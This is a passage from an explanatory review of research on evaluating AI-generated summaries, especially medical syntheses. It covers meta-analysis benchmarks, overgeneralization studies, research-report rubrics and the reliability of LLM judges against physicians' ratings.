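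Six annotators then compared 100 pairs of summaries of about equal length. The researchers expected the reworded summaries to fit in more information, but the annotators found them more informative only 51.1% of the time. In the 2009 competition, by contrast, copying halved the content score. One likely reason for the difference is that the model could trim and join the passages it copied, while the five computer scientists had to take whole sentences. Much of the drop in 2009 may therefore have come from the ban on trimming sentences rather than the lack of new wording.

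The annotators agreed moderately on which summary contained more facts (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32) but very little on which they preferred overall (0.07). As a group, they liked the writers' and the model's summaries equally, but individual annotators leaned in different directions. One of them had also worked as a writer on the project and reworded heavily (a density of 2.5), yet preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. That is close to an even split, so it is weak evidence of a preference for copying, but it does suggest that people who reword a lot when they write won't necessarily favor rewording when they rate. The low agreement on overall preference may also be because many pairs were about equally good.

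### Evidence from newer models

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied how much a leading model copies when summarizing and then had people check the summaries for errors. It is therefore unclear whether the trade-off found in older experiments persists in current models.

*BLooP* comes closest to comparing copied and reworded summaries. Its method gives a bonus to any word that would complete a word pair from the source, so the model copies more. Raters compared summaries of 50 texts, written with and without the bonus by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They judged the version with more copying more faithful in 9 cases, less faithful in 4 and equally faithful in 37. The paper calls this a significant improvement, but a simple sign test on the 13 cases that differed gives a *p*-value of about 0.27. The raters saw no difference in readability.

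*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models, including DeepSeek-V3, on answering questions from a supplied text. When DeepSeek-V3 was told to build its answers only from sentences in the text, its average faithfulness score was 91, compared with 72 and 75 for two more conventional prompts. But the scores came from automatic checkers, and Ladhak and colleagues had found that several such checkers gave higher scores to programs that copied more. Some of the gain may therefore come from the checkers' bias toward copying.

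Other recent studies varied the prompt or the writer rather than the amount of copying. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, found that prompting models to reason explicitly often brought summaries closer to the reference summaries but could make them less faithful. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares human summaries with those of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi models. People and models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of copying.

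A slightly older experiment with GPT-4 is more informative about synthesis, although it also used answers to questions. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had GPT-4 answer with quotations and then rewrite each answer in several ways. A paraphrased version had to keep the same information, while an "entailed" version could leave things out and draw conclusions that followed from the quotations. For a question about whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted and paraphrased answers listed facts about both directors, while the entailed answer began with "No".

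For questions that require combining facts from several sources, paraphrasing did not make the answers more useful to annotators, but the entailed versions were clearly more useful. The entailed answers were also shorter, which may explain some of the improvement. Paraphrasing alone did help when the question asked for an explanation suitable for a third grader. However, annotators took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence against its sources than a quoted one.

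## Tests in which a synthesis has a checkable answer

Raters who judge a synthesis usually have to decide for themselves whether its conclusion is sound. Researchers can avoid much of this judgment by choosing tasks where they know the right conclusion in advance, for example because they can calculate it. The grader then only has to compare the summary with that conclusion. Clinical trials suit this approach because statisticians have a standard way to combine trial results.

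### Pooling trials that disagree

Suppose three small trials compared a painkiller with a placebo, using a pain scale from 0 to 10. The standard error measures how far chance could have shifted each result, and it shrinks as a trial includes more patients.

| Trial | Reduction in pain | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 to 1.8 | No |
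| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.8 to 1.2 | No |
| C | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Yes |
| Pooled | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.2 to 1.2 | Yes |

The simplest form of meta-analysis weights each trial by 1 ÷ (standard error)², which gives weights of 4, 4 and 6.25:

pooled reduction = (4 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 + 6.25 × 1.0) ÷ (4 + 4 + 6.25) = 0.72

A good summary would therefore report that the drug reduces pain by about 0.7 points on average, and probably add that the evidence comes from three small trials. If a program instead wrote "two of three trials found no significant benefit", its summary would be faithful to the sources, but many readers would wrongly conclude that the drug doesn't work.

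The pooled answer still depends on judgment. A reviewer who thought trial C was badly run might exclude it, and trials A and B alone give a reduction of 0.5 that is not significant. But the reviewer makes that choice before seeing any summary, so a summary's wording can't influence it.

### Film reviews and medical trials

DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, used this strategy for films and medicine. For each of 9,095 films, the target was the Tomatometer score, the share of critics' reviews that staff at the website Rotten Tomatoes classed as positive. The medical sources were the trials behind about 2,600 systematic reviews from Cochrane, a non-profit that assesses evidence on treatments. The target was whether each review's meta-analysis had found a significant effect (*p* < 0.05).

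The researchers used other programs to read the conclusion of each summary, which brought back some of the error they wanted to avoid. For films, the program's sentiment scores worked fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84 with the Tomatometer when the program read summaries by Rotten Tomatoes staff.

The medical reader, RobotReviewer, was much weaker. It matched the meta-analysis for 68.6% of the summaries that Cochrane's reviewers wrote. Always answering "not significant" would have been right just as often, because only 31.4% of the meta-analyses in what appears to be the same set were significant. In a review of ibuprofen for children with migraine, the meta-analysis found a significant benefit. The reviewers were suitably cautious, writing that "low quality evidence from two small trials" showed an apparent improvement. RobotReviewer classified this as no significant difference, so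 their synthesis counted as a failure.

The film results are more informative. The sentiment of GPT-4's summaries had a correlation of 0.90 with the Tomatometer, compared with 0.44 to 0.79 for 14 other programs. GPT-4 also did better than the website's staff, but its summaries were about four times as long as theirs, which may have made the sentiment easier to detect. GPT-4 had one of the lowest ROUGE-1 scores, so a program can capture the critics' overall opinion without using many of the reference summary's words.

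DeYoung and colleagues then shuffled the inputs. The order of the reviews shouldn't affect the conclusion, but changing it altered how positive most programs' summaries were. With medical trials, some programs switched between reporting an effect and reporting none. GPT-4 varied less. QT, a program that copies representative sentences, is designed so that the order of the reviews doesn't affect its summary.

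In another test, the researchers took films with mixed reviews and removed the positive reviews in 10% steps until none were left, then did the same with the negative ones. The sentiment of the summaries should have changed to match, but most models' summaries changed too little until the balance of reviews was very different. The sentiment of GPT-4's summaries had a correlation of only 0.68 with that of the reviews it received. The researchers suggest that models may have memorized the original summaries. GPT-4 also received each film's title, so it may have relied on information about the film's reputation from its training data.

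QT, which copies typical sentences, had the highest correlation in this test, at 0.80. If most critics liked a film, the copied sentences will be favorable. A program can therefore reflect the balance of opinion without writing a sentence of its own, although copying is less suitable for explaining that critics disagreed.

### Choosing among several summaries

To improve the results, the researchers also had each program write five different summaries. Another program estimated the share of positive reviews, and they kept the summary whose sentiment was closest to that share. For a summarizer called PRIMERA, the correlation with the Tomatometer rose from 0.78 to 0.88. Two of the researchers compared 100 pairs of PRIMERA's summaries without knowing which was which, and they significantly preferred the selected ones. The pairs came from the fifth of cases with the largest differences in sentiment,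 so the typical benefit is probably smaller.

One method for medical trials kept a summary only if it agreed with the majority of the trials, and otherwise gave no summary. GPT-4 gave none in 45% of cases, yet its accuracy on the rest was 64%. One problem is that a majority vote is a poor substitute for pooling the trials' results. In the painkiller example, two of the three trials found no significant effect, so this method would reject every summary with the right answer.

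### Faithful summaries with the wrong conclusion

Earlier evidence from GPT-3 shows that a summary can be faithful to its sources and still reach a different conclusion than experts do. In *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023) had three people with medical training check GPT-3's summaries of 100 single trials. Most summaries were coherent and included the key results, and the mistakes were mainly minor omissions.

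Three medical experts checked GPT-3's syntheses of the trials in 50 Cochrane reviews. They considered most of the syntheses supported by the material GPT-3 had received, but more than half of the syntheses disagreed with the Cochrane reviewers' conclusions. GPT-3 reported a benefit more often than the reviewers did. It also copied heavily, and the researchers suggest that it may have repeated the findings of some trials without weighing them against the rest.

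GPT-3 was at a disadvantage, though. To fit the trials into its limited memory, the researchers had it summarize each abstract first and then combine the summaries. Details that a reviewer would use to weigh the trials, such as the number of patients, could have disappeared in the first step.

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions, so graders had no summary to interpret. They turned conclusions from 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions, such as whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than medication. The models received the abstracts or full texts of the trials and chose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, got 62.4% right. These models date from early 2025 or before,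 so the score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every trial supported the review's answer, and 41% of the time when none did. This suggests that it had trouble when the right conclusion differed from what the individual trials reported. But DeepSeek V3 had also decided which trials supported the answer. If it misread a trial, it could count the trial as disagreeing and also get the question wrong, which would exaggerate the difference between the two accuracy rates.

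The models did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect". Unlike a pooled average, that answer often depends on how much the reviewers trusted the trials. Other experts might have drawn a conclusion from the same trials, so even a multiple-choice test involves some interpretation.

### Claims broader than the original study

A summary of a single study can also be compared with a fixed standard, namely how far its authors generalized their findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries by 10 models, of which 4,300 covered abstracts and 600 covered full articles. They coded a text as "generalized" if its statements about results included at least one of the following:

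- a generic claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a claim in the present tense
- a recommendation for action

For example, one abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model wrote that the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. A physician could take that as assurance about longer use, which the trial did not test.

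The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of the models' summaries of them, contained a generalized claim. A dash means the researchers did not test that combination.

| Text | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
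| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Most of the models generalized more when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which specialists write for physicians. The odds of a generalized claim were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'.

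The coders agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95, probably because they could often decide from the grammar. In the published breakdown for the four older models, the number of summaries that overgeneralized always equals the number that switched from the past to the present tense. The main results may therefore largely reflect tense. One summary counted as an overgeneralization because it changed "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats among coffee drinkers to "does not significantly increase" them, a change that would mislead few readers.

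Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. They argue that a reader who asks only for a summary should get the original scope, which is reasonable for a single study. The rule works less well for a synthesis of several studies. Cochrane's conclusion that ibuprofen "appears to improve" children's migraine would count as generalized because it is in the present tense, even though systematic reviews exist to draw such conclusions.

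*Generics in science communication* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why the models overgeneralize. It compared survey answers from laypeople, scientists and language models, and the models' answers suggested that they may overrate the credibility of generic claims. It did not repeat the summarization test, so it doesn't show whether newer models still overgeneralize.

### Predicting a diagnosis from a summary

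Another way to check a medical summary is to see whether it still contains enough information for a diagnosis. *DistillNote* (Boll, Boll and colleagues, 2025) used 64,734 hospital admission notes and three summaries of each. The "one-step" summary covers the whole note at once. The "structured" summary has separate sentences on the main complaint, medical history, examination, and social and family background. The "distilled" summary condenses the structured one.

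The researchers trained three language models to predict from each version whether the patient had heart failure. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with heart failure gets a higher risk score than one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Another copy of Phi-4, one of the three models, rated the summaries from 1 to 5.

| Version | Average words | AUROC | Relevance | Freedom from fabrication | Usefulness for decisions |
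|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 | 0.938 | | | |
| One-step | 262 | 0.927 | 4.19 | 3.75 | 3.85 |
| Structured | 195 | 0.921 | 3.96 | 3.70 | 3.53 |
| Distilled | 87 | 0.900 | 3.99 | 3.92 | 3.53 |

The distilled summaries were the most free of fabrication but the worst for prediction. These results are compatible because a short summary has less room for both invented and useful facts. Much of the loss in prediction came from one model, Phi-4, which had an AUROC of 0.873 with the distilled summaries, compared with 0.917 and 0.911 for the other two models. The abstract describes these summaries as "about 20 times smaller" than the notes, but by word count they were about a fifth as long.

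Two clinicians also compared pairs of summaries for 18 of the notes. They preferred the one-step version to the distilled one in 9 of 12 comparisons, both for relevance and for usefulness in decisions, but split evenly on fabrication. On average, they ranked the one-step summaries first, the structured ones second and the distilled ones last, which matches the prediction results. Phi-4's ranking reversed the last two. None of the clinicians' preferences was statistically significant, so these results only weakly suggest that they recognized which summaries had kept the important information better than Phi-4 did.

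DistillNote measures whether a summary keeps the evidence for a diagnosis, not whether it draws the right conclusion from that evidence. The full, unsummarized notes gave the best predictions. A plain list that copied "swollen ankles", "short of breath" and the name of a heart drug could also score well, because the prediction model would do the synthesis. The instructions limited the summarizers to "explicitly documented information". A hospital could use this test to check whether a program leaves out too much, but it would need a different test of the program's reasoning.

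### Synthesis as an item in research-report rubrics

AI research tools search many sources and write long reports, which rarely have one correct conclusion. Some researchers therefore break the expected answer into small items that a grader can check. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides 2,593 criteria for 101 requests, with the criteria sorted into six categories. One category, "synthesis of information", covers whether a report connects its sources or just lists facts. For a request to summarize several studies on renewable energy, a criterion might require the report to identify the overall trends.

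Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for errors. A report earns the full weight if it meets the criterion, half if it partly does, and nothing otherwise. Its score is the weighted total divided by the sum of the positive weights. Among the 2025 versions tested, Google's tool did best, averaging 67.7%, followed by OpenAI's with 66.4% and Perplexity's with 56.6%.

Unlike physicians using the PDSQI-9, graders don't have to decide whether the task called for synthesis, because people write the criteria for each request in advance. This resembles having experts list the warranted inferences before rating begins, and it has the same drawback, since the people writing the criteria may overlook a good synthesis.

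Sharma and colleagues compared the grades of three language models with those of nine human annotators. They measured agreement by calculating an F1 score for each grade and averaging the scores, so a perfect match gives 1. The average was 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades (met or not met) and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. They concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity, but some of the difference would arise anyway, because a guess is more likely to be right with two options than with three. These figures combine all six categories, so they don't show how well graders agree on synthesis.

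The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. Adding short examples raised it by up to about four points, while having a language model rewrite and expand the criteria lowered it by roughly 15 to 22 points. A hospital preparing its own checklist would therefore do well to have physicians write it and include examples.

It is also unclear how often the tools failed at synthesis. The paper attributes 45% to 50% of failures to synthesis and unstated requirements combined, but later gives the same range for unstated requirements alone.

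*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses "synthesis" in a different sense. It had AI tools write the "related work" section, which discusses earlier studies, for 63 research papers. The "knowledge synthesis" score has two parts: how often a language model rates the AI-written section as better organized than the original, and how many of the original's essential facts it includes. OpenAI's research tool scored 86% for organization but only 39% for facts. Neither part measures whether the section draws a sound conclusion from the earlier studies.

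The second part also treats the selection made by one group of authors as correct, although Patel and colleagues acknowledge that many answers can be good. Even when they supplied the important references from the authors' section, the best result for facts was 53%. The tool may have missed important points in those papers or made a different but reasonable selection.

People agreed with the language model on 71.4% of comparisons of organization, 83.3% of decisions about whether a fact was essential, and 65.9% of decisions about whether a reference was important. The first two figures may rest on as few as 7 comparisons and 12 facts, because all the published percentages for organization are multiples of one seventh and all those for facts are multiples of one twelfth.

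Newer tests take more of their checklists from experts' writing. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes one with 9,430 yes-or-no items based on investigative articles. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, which has 21,400 questions with items drawn partly from published survey papers. Some of these items assess how well an answer compares studies. Graders can use such items to credit an answer for a specific comparison that an expert has made.

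### Right answers from poor reasoning

A summary can give the right overall answer for a bad reason. In the painkiller example, one program might weigh all three trials and conclude that the drug works, while another reads only trial C and repeats its finding. Both match the pooled result. A summary claiming that the drug abolishes pain would also match if the grader checks only whether it reports a significant effect.

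Changing the inputs can expose some of these failures. Suppose trials A and B had instead found that pain was 0.5 points worse with the drug, while trial C stayed the same. The pooled reduction would fall to 0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.68. A good summary would therefore no longer report a clear benefit, but a program that relied on trial C alone would still report one.

Most syntheses in medical records have no pooled figure to check them against. No calculation can establish whether a patient's diabetes is poorly controlled because of diet, or whether that matters more for today's visit than an old knee injury. A hospital could still test parts of the reasoning with pairs of records that differ in one fact. In the note about lisinopril, it could move the start of the cough from April to February, before the patient took the drug. A program that still attributed the cough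 to lisinopril would clearly have failed. If the program passed, physicians would still have to decide whether "probably" was the right word in the original summary, and whether the reader needed the explanation.

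## Language models and other automatic graders of synthesis

Physicians need about ten minutes to rate one summary with the PDSQI-9, so a hospital can't have them check every summary it produces. Researchers have tried to automate the work, first with programs that compare wording and later with large language models. Unlike the earlier programs, a language model can be asked whether a conclusion follows from the notes, but its answers are hard to evaluate because the physicians who would serve as the standard often disagree.

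### Early scores that missed the conclusion

Ladhak and colleagues found that some early automatic checkers gave higher scores to programs that copied more. Scores based on a reference summary had other weaknesses, which are clearest on a task that requires synthesis.

Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, studied six programs that read the abstracts of medical studies and wrote the conclusion of a Cochrane review. Two annotators with biomedical training compared about 600 of these conclusions with the ones Cochrane's reviewers had written. They recorded, among other things, whether the two agreed on the direction of effect, such as a benefit or no difference.

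The automatic scores were almost uncorrelated with agreement on direction. The correlation was 0.007 for ROUGE and 0.036 for BERTScore, which uses a language model to match words with similar meanings. It was only −0.060 for Delta-EI, even though that measure was designed to compare the direction of the evidence. Lower Delta-EI scores are better, so a negative correlation is expected.

BERTScore ranked a program called SciSpace first and ROUGE ranked it second, but five people who compared pairs of summaries ranked it last. By the researchers' rough measure, 48% of SciSpace's summaries looked like copies of a single source abstract, the highest share of the six programs. Copying can't fully explain the automatic scores, because the program ROUGE ranked first had the lowest share, at 15%. The human ranking was also somewhat unstable. When Wang and colleagues resampled the five people's choices,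 the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the original one.

The annotators agreed well on the direction of effect, with a kappa of 0.78 for the programs' conclusions and 0.85 for the reviewers'. They agreed less well on the strength of a claim, such as whether the evidence was firm or suggestive, with a kappa of 0.77 for the programs but 0.30 for the reviewers. The programs often repeated stock phrases, which may have made their claims easy to classify, while the reviewers probably hedged in more varied ways. The 0.30 is a rough figure because it comes from at most 20 different conclusions. Still, it suggests that people can agree on what a synthesis concludes but disagree about how strongly it states that conclusion.

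### Asking a language model for a score

An LLM judge is a large language model that receives a source, a summary and a rubric, and returns scores. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges in healthcare, describe an early method called G-Eval. A model such as GPT-4 first writes out the steps for applying a criterion and then fills in a score. G-Eval also uses the probability that the model assigns to each possible score:

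final score = sum of (each possible score × its probability)

G-Eval averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the language model assigns to it. If the model gives a 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 3, the final score is 3.6. This helps separate summaries that would otherwise both get a 4. In its tests, G-Eval matched human ratings better than the other automatic scores did, but its best correlation for individual summaries was only 0.514. It also rated GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones even when people preferred the human ones.

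Genovese and colleagues report that LLM judges agree with clinicians most on objective criteria. In one study they review, five models labeled answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched the clinicians' label 99% of the time for grammar, 68% for missing content and 49% for empathy. The figure for missing content is the most relevant to synthesis, because a judge must detect that a conclusion is missing before it can penalize the omission. Most answers belonged in the same category, which made high agreement easier to reach.

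### An LLM judge for the PDSQI-9

Croxford and colleagues tested eight language models as judges on the summaries from the PDSQI-9 study. Like the physicians, each model received the notes, the summary, the rubric and the specialty of the intended reader. The researchers kept 40 of the 200 summaries for testing. They ran each model seven times and compared its median score with the physicians' median.

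The best judge was o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025 that reasons at length before answering. With five example evaluations in its instructions, it reached an ICC of 0.818. One evaluation took 22 seconds and cost about five cents, compared with ten minutes and an estimated $50 for a physician. A hospital that took the median of seven runs, as the study did, would need about two and a half minutes and 35 cents per summary.

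The models could differ sharply on synthesis. One summary received a median score of 2 from the physicians and a 2 from o3-mini, but GPT-4o gave it a 5 for "grouping pertinent medical themes and integrating them for an overall clinical synopsis". That explanation closely follows the rubric's description of a 5 and mentions nothing specific to the patient. o3-mini gave a more specific reason for its score, that the summary did not prioritize the acute problem for an emergency physician. One example can't show how often either model is right, but synthesis was also one of the three items, along with organization and citations, on which o3-mini improved most over GPT-4o across the test.

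The ICC of 0.818 measures the reliability of the average of two sets of scores, the judge's medians and the physicians' medians. The equivalent for a single set is 0.818 ÷ (2 − 0.818), or about 0.69, close to the published Krippendorff's alpha of 0.677. This form of ICC also ignores any consistent difference in severity, and o3-mini was more lenient than the physicians, typically giving the same score or one point higher.

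The figure also seems to combine all the items. Its 95% confidence interval, from 0.772 to 0.854, is about as narrow as expected from 300 pairs of scores, or roughly eight for each summary. With only 40 pairs, it would run from about 0.66 to 0.90. A judge can fail completely on one item and still have a high pooled ICC. If it matched the physicians perfectly on seven items and scored synthesis at random, its pooled ICC would be about 0.93, assuming that all eight items had the same average and spread. Croxford and colleagues did not publish a separate ICC for synthesis or report how often the judge agreed with the physicians on the abstraction check.

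The researchers also added the judge to the group of physicians or substituted it for one of them, and the group's ICC did not change significantly. This is a weak test, because one poor rater has little effect on a large group. If the average of seven physicians' scores has an ICC of 0.90, adding an eighth rater who scores at random lowers it only to about 0.85.

### The Essen audit

In November 2026, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues at University Hospital Essen and partner institutions published *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, which reports results for individual items. They tested six open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. One of their four German datasets contained 97 summaries of nursing records. At least four experts had rated each summary on a version of the PDSQI-9 that included an item called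 "abstractive".

The team gave each model the criteria in three forms: as written, with detailed rules from the experts' training, and with example judgments. It also had a panel of three of the models vote. The average distance from the experts' median on the abstractive item ranged from 0.40 to 2.39 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model and instructions. Agreement, measured with Gwet's AC2, ranged from −0.25 to 0.95 with a median of 0.90, so most combinations of model and instructions did well and a few did very badly.

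The team then examined what would happen if a hospital replaced its experts with a judge. It chose gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and gave it example judgments, because this combination had aligned well with the experts overall. The table shows how the model's scores for the nursing summaries differed from the experts' scores. The last column is the share of summaries the model overrated minus the share it underrated.

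| Item | Average difference in points | Net share overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | −1.05 | −69% |
| Abstractive | −0.99 | −64% |
| Useful | −0.21 | −21% |
| Comprehensible | +0.32 | +32% |
| Cited | +0.49 | +23% |
| Organized | +0.53 | +49% |
| Accurate | +0.56 | +29% |

The judge scored the abstractive item about a point too low, yet it looks almost perfectly calibrated overall because the seven differences average −0.05 points. A hospital that used it to compare programs might reject one that synthesized well, and might also trust a program's accuracy more than the experts did.

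Adding a point to every abstractive score would not fix this. The net figure of −64% corresponds to 62 of the 97 summaries. If the judge overrated none, it underrated those 62 by about 1.5 points on average and scored the other 35 correctly. An extra point would then leave many of the 62 too low and make the other 35 too high.

The median AC2 of 0.90 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because when experts give most summaries the same score, a judge can reach a high AC2 by always giving that score. Suppose the experts' median is 4 for 80% of summaries and 5 for the rest, and a judge gives every summary a 4. Its scores don't separate the better summaries from the rest, yet its AC2 with the usual weights is about 0.98 and its average error is only 0.2 points. Cohen's kappa would be zero. High agreement on the abstractive item therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a judge recognizes good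 synthesis.

Asking the judges to choose between two summaries did not solve the problem either. In a separate test with 35 pairs of discharge summaries, the judges changed their choice in 17% to 34% of cases when the researchers reversed the order. The experts preferred the human-written summary in about 85% of all comparisons, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 66%.

### How both studies can be right

The two studies seem to contradict each other partly because Croxford and colleagues highlighted their best judge, while Pakull and colleagues emphasized how much the results varied. The judges in Croxford's study also varied widely. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE had an ICC of 0.186, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.332 to 0.004 when the researchers added an example evaluation to its instructions. Both studies suggest that a hospital that picks a model without testing it could end up with a very poor judge.

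The studies also differed in most other respects.

| | PDSQI-9 judge | Essen audit, nursing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English | German |
| Summaries | 40, by three models that had instructions to make some mistakes | 97, by one model |
| Judges | Eight models, including two closed-source ones from OpenAI | Six open-weight models |
| Main measure | ICC, apparently for all items together | Average error and AC2 for each item |

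The difference in the summaries probably matters a great deal, because deliberate mistakes widen the range of quality, which raises the ICC. The summaries the Essen judges graded varied less. Consistent harshness or leniency also counts toward the average error but not the ICC.

The studies disagree more directly about whether reasoning helps models grade summaries. Croxford and colleagues attributed o3-mini's advantage over GPT-4o on items such as synthesis to its ability to reason, but the two models differ in many other ways. The Essen team made a closer comparison, using versions of Qwen3-235B with and without extended reasoning. On the nursing summaries, the reasoning version had larger errors with two of the three kinds of instructions, though reasoning may still help other models.

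The Essen team's detailed rules came from the codebook used to train the human raters, yet they increased the average error of all six models. Some models did particularly badly on the abstractive and thorough items. Pakull and colleagues suggest that the rules override the meaning a model has already learned for a word such as "thorough", an explanation that is plausible but untested. In a medical question-answering study that Genovese and colleagues review, however, detailed guidelines helped reduce a GPT-4o judge's average error from 1.20 to 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

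Examples also had mixed effects. In Essen, they significantly reduced the errors of three models and slightly increased those of a fourth. In the PDSQI-9 test, they raised o3-mini's ICC from 0.803 to 0.818 and lowered GPT-4o's from 0.730 to 0.698, though both changes are small enough to be chance. Croxford and colleagues recommend that hospitals leave the wording of their instructions unchanged. That makes sense for o3-mini on similar English notes. A hospital that uses another model or language should test several versions of the instructions and check synthesis separately for each.

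All the judges in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Current models may make far fewer errors, but using better models won't establish the right score when physicians disagree.

### What it means to match a median

A median can misrepresent a divided panel, especially on the PDSQI-9's synthesis scale. Suppose two physicians read a summary that attributes a patient's high blood sugar to diet. One gives it a 5 because the reasoning seems sound, and the other gives it a 1 because the reasoning seems wrong. The median is 3, which on this scale describes a summary that lists facts without connecting them, and neither physician thinks that. An automatic grader that gives a 3 matches the median exactly, but its score is the only one of the three that is clearly mistaken, because the summary does connect the high blood sugar to diet.

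The abstraction check can also make the median score misleading. If three of five physicians answer that the notes called for no abstraction, and the other two give a 4 and a 5, the median of the available scores is 4.5, which leaves out the majority's opinion. A judge that gave a 4 would look almost perfect, although most of the physicians thought there was nothing to score.

Disagreement among the physicians also limits how closely even an ideal judge can match their scores. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, the average synthesis score of five physicians had an ICC of 0.61, so a perfect measure would correlate with that average at only about 0.78. A judge could exceed this only by luck or by learning the habits of those particular physicians.

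Disagreement among physicians makes it easy to claim that an automatic judge performs as well as a physician. A single physician's synthesis scores had an ICC of about 0.24, so their correlation with the average of five others would be about √(0.24 × 0.61), or 0.38, where 0.61 is the reliability of that average. A judge with a correlation of 0.50 would beat the typical physician but would account for only a quarter of the variation in the panel's average.

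The Essen results may show the same effect. The team compared the models with a threshold based on the experts' own errors, which was 0.53 points for summaries of medical reports and 0.82 for nursing summaries. Every model was significantly worse than the experts on the medical reports, but most were statistically indistinguishable from them on the nursing summaries. The looser threshold probably accounts for some of the models' success on the nursing summaries.

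One alternative is to compare the judge's scores with all the experts' scores. The Essen team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of scores have the same distribution and, in its usual form, 1 when they have no score in common. If four experts all give a 3 and the judge gives a 4, the divergence is 1. If the experts give a 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives a 4, it is about 0.55.

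By this measure, the judges that scored single summaries diverged most from the experts on summaries where the experts were unanimous. Pakull and colleagues consider this especially worrying because clinicians are most likely to trust a judge in such cases. But they acknowledge that the measure is much stricter when experts agree, as the example shows. The judges' average error was slightly smaller on the summaries where the experts were unanimous.

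Another option is a panel of models set up to disagree. Croxford and colleagues gave copies of o3-mini different roles, such as a lenient and a strict grader, and had another copy make the final decision. The panel's ICC was 0.768, lower than that of o3-mini alone, although its errors fell more evenly above and below the physicians' scores. The different roles didn't always produce different scores. For one summary, the strict and lenient graders both gave organization a 5, which became the panel's score, while the physicians' median and the score from o3-mini alone were both 3.

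Models can also disagree for reasons that have little to do with the text. In *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System*, Gładysz, Fiumedinisi and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3, GPT-4 and o1-preview rate notes about simulated patients on ten items, including synthesis. The median total was above 47 out of 50, but Krippendorff's alpha was −0.433. If three raters differ only in how generous they are and see no difference between the notes, alpha is about −0.5. The scores therefore seem to have depended mostly on which model gave them. The alpha is for the total score, not synthesis alone, and the instructions described only the top and bottom of the scale.

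LLM judges do better on narrow questions that physicians can agree on. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a 2026 study of patients' questions about surgery, a judge sorted AI answers into four categories. It matched the physicians' reference labels 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. Evaluators could divide synthesis into similarly narrow questions, such as whether the facts support the summary's conclusion.

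Researchers would still have to validate the answers to each question. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI CONSILIUM*, a set of tests for AI second opinions, that a judge needs physicians' ratings for each criterion. They calibrated their judge on 110 cases and kept another 190 for evaluating the AI systems. For synthesis, it would be sensible to score a judge against the physicians' answer where they agree, and to report separately which of their answers it matches where they don't. That requires a large set of summaries, because the physicians in the PDSQI-9 study were unanimous about the abstraction check for only 8.5% of summaries. At that rate, a test set of 40 would contain three or four with an undisputed answer.
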